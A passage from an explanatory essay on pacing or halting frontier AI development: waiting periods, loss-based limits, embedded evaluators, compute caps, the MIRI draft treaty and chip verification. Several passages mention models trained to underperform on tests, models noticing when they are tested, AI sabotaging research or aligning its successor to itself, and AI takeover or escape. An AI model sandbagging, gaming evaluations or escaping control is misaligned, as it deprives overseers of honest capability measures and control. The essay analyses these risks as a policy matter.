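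The law could close that loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The second step would then be 11 points up and would trigger the limit. Other ways around the rule are harder to close:

- The company could build a model that excels at AI research but does badly enough at other things to keep its overall score down.
- It could train a model to underperform on the tests.
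- It could have the new model write thousands of worked examples, train the older model on them, and use the older model for research.
- It could describe capability research as safety research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

Deliberate underperformance may be the easiest of these to catch. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests training the suspect model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability. Automated auditors could also review the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to hide its abilities.

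The law also has to define when the wait begins. A commenter under the proposal by AI Futures Project pointed out that it is hard to tell when training has ended. The company's engineers start using Heron in September, but its training doesn't finish until December. A 90-day wait that began with internal use would end before the company started training Egret in January. A wait that began when training ended would last until March, but a carelessly written law might let engineers use the unfinished Heron throughout the autumn. The law would also have to cover unfinished versions and specify which of the company's frequent updates start a new wait.

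A compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A speed limit that used California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed them.

### Limits tied to safety research

A company can satisfy a waiting period just by waiting, whereas a limit tied to safety research would hold it back until researchers had achieved something. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed the most concrete version of such a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he published his company's measurements and argued for a shared measure of capability.

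Developers would pair each limit with a safety milestone they had to reach before crossing it. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and he expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

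Pachocki's preferred measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower number means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

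OpenAI is approaching that range faster than it used to. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing a range 0.02 wide would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. If the safety milestone took a year to reach, the limit would hold back pretraining for most of that year, so it would be closer to a halt than to pacing.

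Log-perplexity has some advantages over compute as a measure. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently, as a METR researcher argues in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Log-perplexity reflects those gains, which a compute threshold misses, whether a person or an AI discovered them.

The main weakness of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss despite the 22-point difference in their capability. As Lorica explains, a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment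 problems of its own. Companies could also spend the time finding better ways to train.

Comparisons between companies are unreliable too. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 140 has an average of 0.50 and so looks much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

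Measuring safety progress is harder than measuring capabilities. Two researchers can calculate a model's loss on the same text and get the same answer, but they might never agree that a new monitor is good enough. Pachocki wants an industry standard, which would give developers a large say in both the limit and the milestone. They would then face the same conflict of interest that weakened their if-then commitments. Amodei's law would let government agencies or licensed third parties block training. AI Futures Project wants the government to learn to measure models itself, partly with private tests that companies can't train for.

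A capability limit with a credible outside judge would reverse the burden of proof in most if-then commitments. A company would have to stop at an agreed level until someone showed that safety research had caught up, and it would keep waiting if researchers found no answer. But a badly chosen milestone could hold back harmless models for years, or let dangerous ones through once researchers had solved the wrong problem.

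### Four ways to pace American companies

AI Futures Project goes further than Amodei. It offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty, and recommends choosing only one of the middle two.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
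| Compute minimums | Use at least 70% of it for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | A customer could generate training data and sell it back |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Companies could dispute what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep their estimated risk below a limit | Companies would press the assessors for low estimates |

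The minimums would leave 5% for capability research. Requiring companies to publish their safety research avoids arguments about whether it is really safety research. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would be paying for results it had to share with competitors. The proposal is to start with a minimum of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it, because publishing too much could discourage researchers from testing safety methods on a company's most advanced systems.

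The nine-month rule is similar to Amodei's speed limit but much stronger. If capability doubled every four months, the newest model would be almost five times as capable as a nine-month-old one. The public would usually be able to use a model before it helped build its successors, which would give society time to notice problems. AI would also take longer to become able to sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

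The paper argues that a well-run risk cap would be best. Fixed rules gain most of their extra time at lower capability levels, when AI is less dangerous and less helpful to safety researchers. Under a risk cap, a company could move faster when it had good evidence of safety, or switch to less efficient but safer methods. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would average their estimates.

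Their example allows each of three companies a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding a takeover for n months would be 0.99³ⁿ. After 17 months, that is about 60%, so the chance of a takeover is about 40%. They acknowledge that this sounds high, and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They defend it on the grounds that unrestricted development carries a 75% risk in the same example.

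Probably no one can estimate these risks precisely enough to tell 1% a month from 3%. According to the proposal itself, an existing outside assessment by METR gives no numerical estimates. A regulator would probably do better to start with a simple rule that auditors can check, even though it will sometimes slow the wrong work.

### The legal route

The proposal is weakest on the law. It assumes that the federal government will enforce the proposed rules and could start today with little preparation, but it doesn't identify a statute that would allow this. It mentions the Defense Production Act only as a possible way to control companies' supply of computing power. It acknowledges that some of the options may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits. Agreements between companies or state laws are possible alternatives.

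A commenter on the proposal argued that no existing statute would be adequate. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct production, but officials would be using it to reduce data centres' output. The president's emergency economic powers also look inadequate, since the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that they don't authorise peacetime tariffs. The commenter estimated that a new statute and the rules under it would take four to six years. The proposal's authors all want aggressive pacing by the time AI fully automates software engineering, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030.

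Another commenter replied that Congress can pass an emergency law within days, and that the administration had already restricted models without clear authority. Both points are true, but they don't show that the government could begin today. A company might comply with an informal request for two weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but it is much less likely to give up most of its research for a year without going to court.

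A waiting period may be easier to put in place than the other options, because Congress could write the number of days into the statute. An agency would still have to decide which models to cover and check that companies complied, so it would help if Congress drafted the law before a crisis created enough support to pass it.

### Evaluators who can look and supervisors who can stop

A company's public releases don't show whether its engineers used a new model on day 13, so someone has to read the logs and decide which work counted as capability research. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the step that would make the other steps verifiable. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Anthropic has started working with them. AI Futures Project adds that AI systems could do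 some of the auditing without leaking trade secrets, because an auditor can wipe their memories afterwards.

One commenter on the AI Futures proposal pointed out that METR's access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it just when a finding might delay training. Another commenter replied that companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could redact findings and withdraw.

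Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows what Anthropic's plan lacks. The bank doesn't pay its supervisor, who can question the bank, then warn it, then give it orders, and can ultimately act, for instance by blocking a dividend or requiring the bank to raise more capital. An evaluator with only a desk and the right to publish has neither that financial independence nor those powers.

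| | Embedded evaluator | Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, if the company agrees | Like an employee's, under a contract | A legal right |
| Pay | No guarantee of independent funding | A pooled fund that an independent body runs | The state or a levy on banks |
| Dismissal | The company can end the arrangement | The company can't dismiss whoever holds the stop | The bank has no say |
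| Power to stop | None | A short, published list of actions | Orders, up to withdrawing a licence |

The pooled fund would prevent a company from cutting off funding to people who criticised it. An evaluator would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor block the start of any training run above a set amount of compute, the release of any model above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

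Suppose Amara Osei, an evaluator at Heron's maker, discovers in August that Heron can break into well-defended networks. She writes to Ingrid Holm, the head of research operations, who has two days to reply. The board then has five days, and the independent body has seven. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 8% in those two weeks. That delay is tolerable, but Osei could still lose the argument because of how the list is worded. A supervisor could stop Heron from running outside its closed environment, but nothing on the list would prevent Heron from designing Egret inside it, so the contract would need to include the speed limit too.

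Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to weaken the arrangement in similar ways. A company might add exceptions to the evaluators' access, or write a list of triggers that never apply. They test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Arthur Andersen, for example, was earning millions from Enron when it approved the company's accounts. NASA requires independent managers, a separate budget and technical independence for the teams that check software on which astronauts' lives depend.

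The comparison with banking also has limits. A bank supervisor can measure a bank's capital against a legal minimum, but there is no equivalent number for an AI company's safety. Supervisors also depend on the organisations they supervise for information and expertise, probably more so in AI, where most of the experts work for a few companies. Even a bank supervisor with strong powers may hesitate to use them, as happened with Credit Suisse.

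Bank supervision began without a statute. Before America had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house, which inspected members when rumours spread about them and suspended or expelled any that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think AI companies could likewise start with a contract and let a law follow. A contract would be much quicker than waiting for Congress, and it could give an outsider real power to stop a company's work. But banks feared expulsion because they needed the other members to do business. An AI company doesn't need its rivals' approval to train a model, so without a law it could leave when obeying became expensive.

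## Caps on computing power and an international halt

Most plans for a halt (an enforced stop to AI development beyond a stated level, with conditions for resuming) state that level in compute, because even a company that abandons a contract with its rivals needs a great many chips to train a frontier model. Software is easy to copy and send across a border, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few firms can make good ones. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The Dutch firm ASML alone supplies the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage for people who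 want to restrain AI.

The sum that gives a training run's total compute can also be turned round, to show how long a run of a given size would take:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40% of full speed. With 1,000 of them, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

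10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times larger than one of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would take 100,000 chips about 290 days (2.5 × 10⁷ seconds). A large room can hold 1,000 chips, but 100,000 fill a data centre that is very hard to hide. A lower cap therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller facilities.

### Three places to draw the line

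In a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. An international technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

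The ban's threshold is lower than the amount of computing many developers had already used. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they chose a number low enough to leave room for error. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

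Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute sets his limit a thousand times higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes at most 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The running limit equals the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. It applies to connected models as a single system, so a company couldn't get around it by linking many smaller ones. Aguirre intends the two caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Below them, he would rely on licences, and on strict liability for systems that are at once highly capable, autonomous and general.

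His counting rules, set out in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, are unusually strict. A model's total includes the compute that went into any other model that produced its training data. Suppose Heron, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, generated the training data for Egret, and Egret's own training took another 5 × 10²⁶. Egret would count as at least 8 × 10²⁶, and a third model trained on Egret's output would have at most 2 × 10²⁶ left under the 10²⁷ cap. A series of models trained on one another's output would soon reach the cap.

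Even so, 10²⁷ may be too high to restrain much. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that, so the company could have trained them under Aguirre's cap unless the wider count raised their totals more than tenfold.

*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, starts from limits on what AI systems may do rather than a cap on computing power. Its first phase is a set of national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (starship006, 2024) lists the conditions those laws would have to meet: no AI that improves other AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no "unbounded" AI, and a limit that keeps general intelligence below the superhuman level. The plan regulates compute by requiring licences for models above a certain size.

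| Design | What would happen to Heron | When people could go further |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody could train it, because it is 300 times over the limit | Alignment researchers have years of successes behind them, experts agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution |
| Keep the Future Human | The company could train it with a licence | An international agency judges a higher cap safe, for example because developers can prove that their systems are safe |
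| *A Narrow Path* | Its hacking ability would probably rule it out, if anyone foresaw it | International institutions are stable, and scientists can measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design |

All three designs put the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume. None includes a test that researchers could run now, and it isn't obvious how they would pass one. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too primitive to be worth a pause, researchers limited to today's models might likewise build up years of successes that mean little for superintelligence. But today's models already misbehave enough to give researchers plenty to work on before they need stronger ones. Scher and colleagues also want time for problems other than alignment, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but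 they don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough.

The halt would also be expensive. starship006 objects that the conditions in *A Narrow Path* are costly and that meeting them would require unpopular measures. A ban on AI that improves AI would outlaw work that frontier companies now do every day. Scher and colleagues accept that their own draft would give up useful technology and hurt financial markets. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these losses, so most of the disagreement is about whether the chance is close to 10%.

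### How better algorithms wear a cap away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ r^t

A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models every year. How fast this happens depends on r, which is hard to pin down.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the newest comparison of estimates of algorithmic progress, several of which are about a factor of 3 a year. In pretraining, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. Better algorithms also cut the price of running open-weight models of a given ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year. However, the pretraining figure describes models from 2012 to 2023, before developers began to gain so much from post-training.

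Estimates that include more recent models tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rough best guess of about 10× per year after including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports a median of about 10×, but its individual results range from 2× to 400×, and it describes its method as quite unreliable. The highest serious estimate is about 60×, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached.

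How long a cap would last depends greatly on which of these figures it uses. One example is a model that would need 10²⁷ FLOP today, the most that Aguirre would allow.

| The same ability would need only | If r = 3 | If r = 10 | If r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | after 2.1 years | after 1 year | after 7 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban in the draft treaty | after 6.3 years | after 3 years | after 20 months |
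| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts in the draft treaty | after 10.5 years | after 5 years | after 2.8 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, developers could build such a model within about six years without breaking the draft treaty's ban. That is much less than the 20 years *A Narrow Path* aims for.

The factor of 60 probably overstates the danger of someone going beyond today's frontier. Catching up is so quick partly because a developer can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, and during a halt there would be no stronger model to learn from. But the factor may be right for how soon a small group could reach a level that the leading companies had reached before they stopped.

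A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better algorithms help large runs far more than small ones. Another study had put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain might be only 20-fold. If new ideas help mainly at a large scale, people who can train only small models will benefit less from them. This is a little encouraging, but the paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft treaty's threshold for a ban, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds near the cap.

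Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A regulator who had planned for a threefold reduction each year would have faced about two years of progress at once.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

One response is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, approved it. This is much quicker than the eight months an American agency might need for an ordinary rule. However, either country could veto a lower cap it opposed.

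But inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 3 a year, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than a single chip after three. Eventually inspectors would be monitoring people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Aguirre also accepts that a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for very long if the compute needed for the most capable AI fell as fast as it did in image recognition, by a factor of 2.5 a year for a given performance.

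That is the main argument for restricting research as well as compute. The draft treaty covers four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI
- methods of spreading training over many unmonitored sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient chips

Officials would classify each project as "controlled", meaning governments watch it, or "banned". Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing illnesses or discovering drugs, could continue as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

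Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible for AI because so few people are critical to the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from banned research. They could also pay researchers to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

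Epoch AI's analysis suggests that much of the progress comes from better training data rather than clever algorithms, so the rules would also have to cover the people who prepare data. The draft's list of approved techniques does cover data, but this makes it a much broader restriction than a ban on a few kinds of experiment. A small team with ordinary computers might also find an entirely different way to build AI, and neither chip inspectors nor intelligence agencies would be likely to notice.

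American courts might object as well. Since 1946, the government has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private. In 1979 it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine had worked out about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated free speech.

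A halt with no limits on research would still gain several years if r is near 3. It would not gain decades at any rate that people have estimated, so anyone who wants a halt that long also has to defend limits on research.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

To enforce a cap, governments have to find the existing chips, follow the new ones, and check what all of them are doing.

The hardest part is finding the AI chips that already exist. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100s' worth of them, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If inspectors located 99%, the missing 1% would be equivalent to 150,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under five hours and a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 190 days if they were gathered in one place and run at 40% of full speed. As Scher and colleagues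 argue, the number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. The total has also kept growing, by a factor of about 2.6 in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The missing chips would probably be scattered, and large groups are easy to spot. Epoch AI's count implies that 100,000 H100s need roughly 70 megawatts of electricity, while 1,000 need less than one. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their cap may therefore be hard to enforce, because 1,000 chips can complete a forbidden run in a month.

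The proposed treaty would set the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. With efficient settings, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every larger cluster into a declared site and give the technical body a register of its chips. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until an inspector certified their destruction. Governments could use sales records, tip-offs from staff and searches to find undeclared clusters.

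New AI chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and member countries would not normally sell any to countries outside the treaty. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so inspectors could replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. They could also monitor the site's power use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

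Proponents disagree about how much the chips themselves could help. Aguirre believes current chips already have the features needed for a first version of his plan. A chip could carry a secret key, for example, and sign its replies to a station at a known location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Other features could limit a chip's connections to approved neighbours, or stop it after a set amount of computing until an authority renewed its permission.

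Scher and colleagues think that today's chips have too many security flaws for built-in controls to be reliable, and that a determined government could get around them. They expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and would keep inspectors on site until then. Their caution seems wise for a treaty between superpowers. Phone makers use similar features to lock stolen phones, but governments have far more resources than thieves to break them.

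If a country suspected that another was hiding something, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The executive council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. The veto is still a weakness, because these are the two countries that most need watching.

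Someone could also try to train a model across many small sites, using 63 clusters of 16 chips to match a group of 1,000. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are, but an inspector has to discover the network first. Slow connections between sites currently make such training inefficient, but researchers at large companies and in small groups are working on that problem and publishing their results.

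### How governments could lose the option

Verification gets harder the longer governments wait. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett identifies 15 ways this could happen, sorts them into four groups, and grades how hard each would be to undo. He also worked on the MIRI draft and uses its system of caps and inspections as his model of what restraint would require.

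| Group | What could happen | Could governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread to too many places, or many more factories learn to make them | With difficulty |
| Hardware | Someone learns to fool the monitoring | Yes |
| Thresholds | Developers learn to train across small sites, or limits on research fail | With difficulty |
| Thresholds | Algorithms keep improving, or a new approach needs far less compute | Almost impossible |
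| Models | A developer builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or one that can survive on its own | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or power spreads to more countries | With difficulty |
| Politics | AI companies gain too much influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody will punish cheating | Yes |

Political obstacles get most of the attention today, but governments could reverse several of them, unlike most of the technical obstacles. If a government waits for the politics to improve, inspectors may by then be unable to enforce the agreement.

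A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model, but somebody else can run it on a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, so if a company says it has deleted a dangerous model, nobody else can confirm that no copy survives. Once such a model exists, governments would have to watch what people do with even small groups of chips, which is far harder than watching for large training runs. Barnett concludes that governments need to act before anyone trains one.

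He uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. Some may already exist by that definition, since Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI that speeds up research. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft let people keep using existing models, partly because those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption now looks wrong. If governments signed the same text today, companies could stop training and have their current models look for better algorithms instead. The research limits would forbid this, but interviews with human researchers wouldn't reveal it.

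A halt may still be possible, because the companies keep the weights of their most capable models private and inspectors would have only a few places to watch. But a halt in 2026 would have to include monitoring how those companies use their models, which the 2025 draft was meant to avoid.

Nobody knows exactly how many untracked chips, or what score on a test, would make restraint impossible, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could record where chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report what their models can do.

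None of these measures would stop AI development. Barnett thinks they would cost relatively little, though chip makers and small buyers may disagree. The best argument for them is that they would be useful even to a government that doesn't want a halt. To enforce a speed limit or license the largest training runs, it would also need to know who has the chips and what they are doing with them.

### If China doesn't stop

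The most common objection to a halt is that China would carry on. Scher and colleagues agree that the United States would gain little by stopping alone. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore starts with the United States and China, and relies on them to bring in every other country by offering access to chips and security guarantees and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

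China might have reason to sign because it is well behind in computing power, and a government that is behind has less to lose from a halt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger, although one site can't represent a whole country. A halt would be harder to sell in Washington, because the United States would be giving up its lead. China's interest in a deal could also fade as its factories learn to make better chips.

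Racing isn't a safe alternative if the danger is real. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher argues that racing to beat China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks those problems are easy or that superintelligence is a long way off.

Even if China and the United States signed a treaty, either might cheat. The precedent that advocates cite most for checking compliance is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, it allowed inspectors to wait outside certain former missile factories, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it. The Americans and the Soviets agreed to this despite deep mistrust. Barnett makes the same point about the START nuclear weapons treaties of the 1990s.

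These treaties show that rivals will accept intrusive inspections when they fear the alternative enough. They are a less useful guide to inspecting data centres. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty did not have to go inside the factories, because they could recognise a missile by its size. Nobody can tell from outside a building whether its chips are being used to answer questions or to train a forbidden model. The treaty also left both sides with thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have mattered little, whereas one successful secret project could defeat the purpose of an AI halt. The missile treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

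The International Atomic Energy Agency is a closer comparison. It monitors more than 700 nuclear sites, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, to check that countries use their nuclear material peacefully. North Korea still left the non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb. Under the MIRI draft, a country that wanted to leave would first have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters, which seems very unlikely for either superpower.

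Beijing might also struggle to enforce a halt at home. In the 2010s some provincial officials under-reported air pollution to protect local industry, and the central government got better results only after it sent in its own inspection teams. Local officials who are proud of an AI company might behave the same way. American states compete for data centres too, so the United States partly shares this problem.

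Diplomats can start with something much smaller. Scher and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the United States and China set up hotlines for AI, and the US–China incident hotline of September 2026 is a step in that direction. It could keep one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. The hotline is evidence against the claim that the two countries can't cooperate at all, but it doesn't address the fear that one of them would cheat, because it neither limits training nor helps either side locate the other's chips.

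Some strategists would rely on threats instead of trust. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could deter one another through sabotage. If one country seemed close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals could disrupt the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Each country would hold back because it knew this. The three men call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

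The attraction of threatening to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects is that it requires no treaty. The MIRI draft agreement contains a similar threat, which its members could carry out only as a last resort and would have to justify in public. Such attacks have precedents in Iran, where the United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm to wreck centrifuges in about 2010, and where both countries bombed nuclear sites in June 2025.

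But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American president would think much harder before bombing a data centre in China, and Chinese leaders know that. Members of the draft treaty promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but few governments would keep that promise if they were the ones attacked. It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Training a model that is slightly better than the last one looks much like training one that is dangerously better, so a nervous government might strike too early or wait too long. It could also sabotage only the projects it had found, so a country that relied on threats would still need to know where its rival's chips were and what they were being used for, which is most of what the treaty's inspectors are meant to find out.

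## Whether a state's power to stop AI is humanity's control

Critics of reactive rules usually want humanity to control AI development, but there is no world parliament and there has never been a global vote. Some smaller group would have to decide on humanity's behalf. Treaty inspectors and hackers sent to sabotage a rival's data centre, for example, would work for governments.

Suppose the American government ordered Heron's maker to abandon Egret. A nurse in Nairobi might be safer because nobody could use Egret to attack her hospital, but her patients might wait longer for a drug that Egret would have helped discover. Neither she nor her patients could vote for or against the officials who gave the order. They had no vote in the company either, so they would still have no control over what happened to Egret.

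| Who holds the power | Who decides | Who must obey without a vote | Who can remove the deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Executives and boards | Nearly everyone | Directors and shareholders |
| One government, such as the United States | The president, Congress and federal agencies | Everyone outside the country, about 96% of the world's people | American voters |
| The United States and China | Both governments, each with a veto | People in every other country, and in China too | American voters on one side, the Communist Party on the other |
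| An international body | Officials whom member governments appoint | People who can't vote out their own government, and countries that refuse to join | Member governments |
| The public | Voters, through referendums or legislatures | Children, future generations and people without free elections | Voters |

Voters can influence an international body only indirectly, although it sounds the most representative of humanity. Someone who disliked the body's decisions would have to change their own government, which would then have to persuade the others. The arrangement in the last row is the most legitimate and the least developed. Its closest equivalent today would be a treaty that every member's legislature had to approve and later renew.

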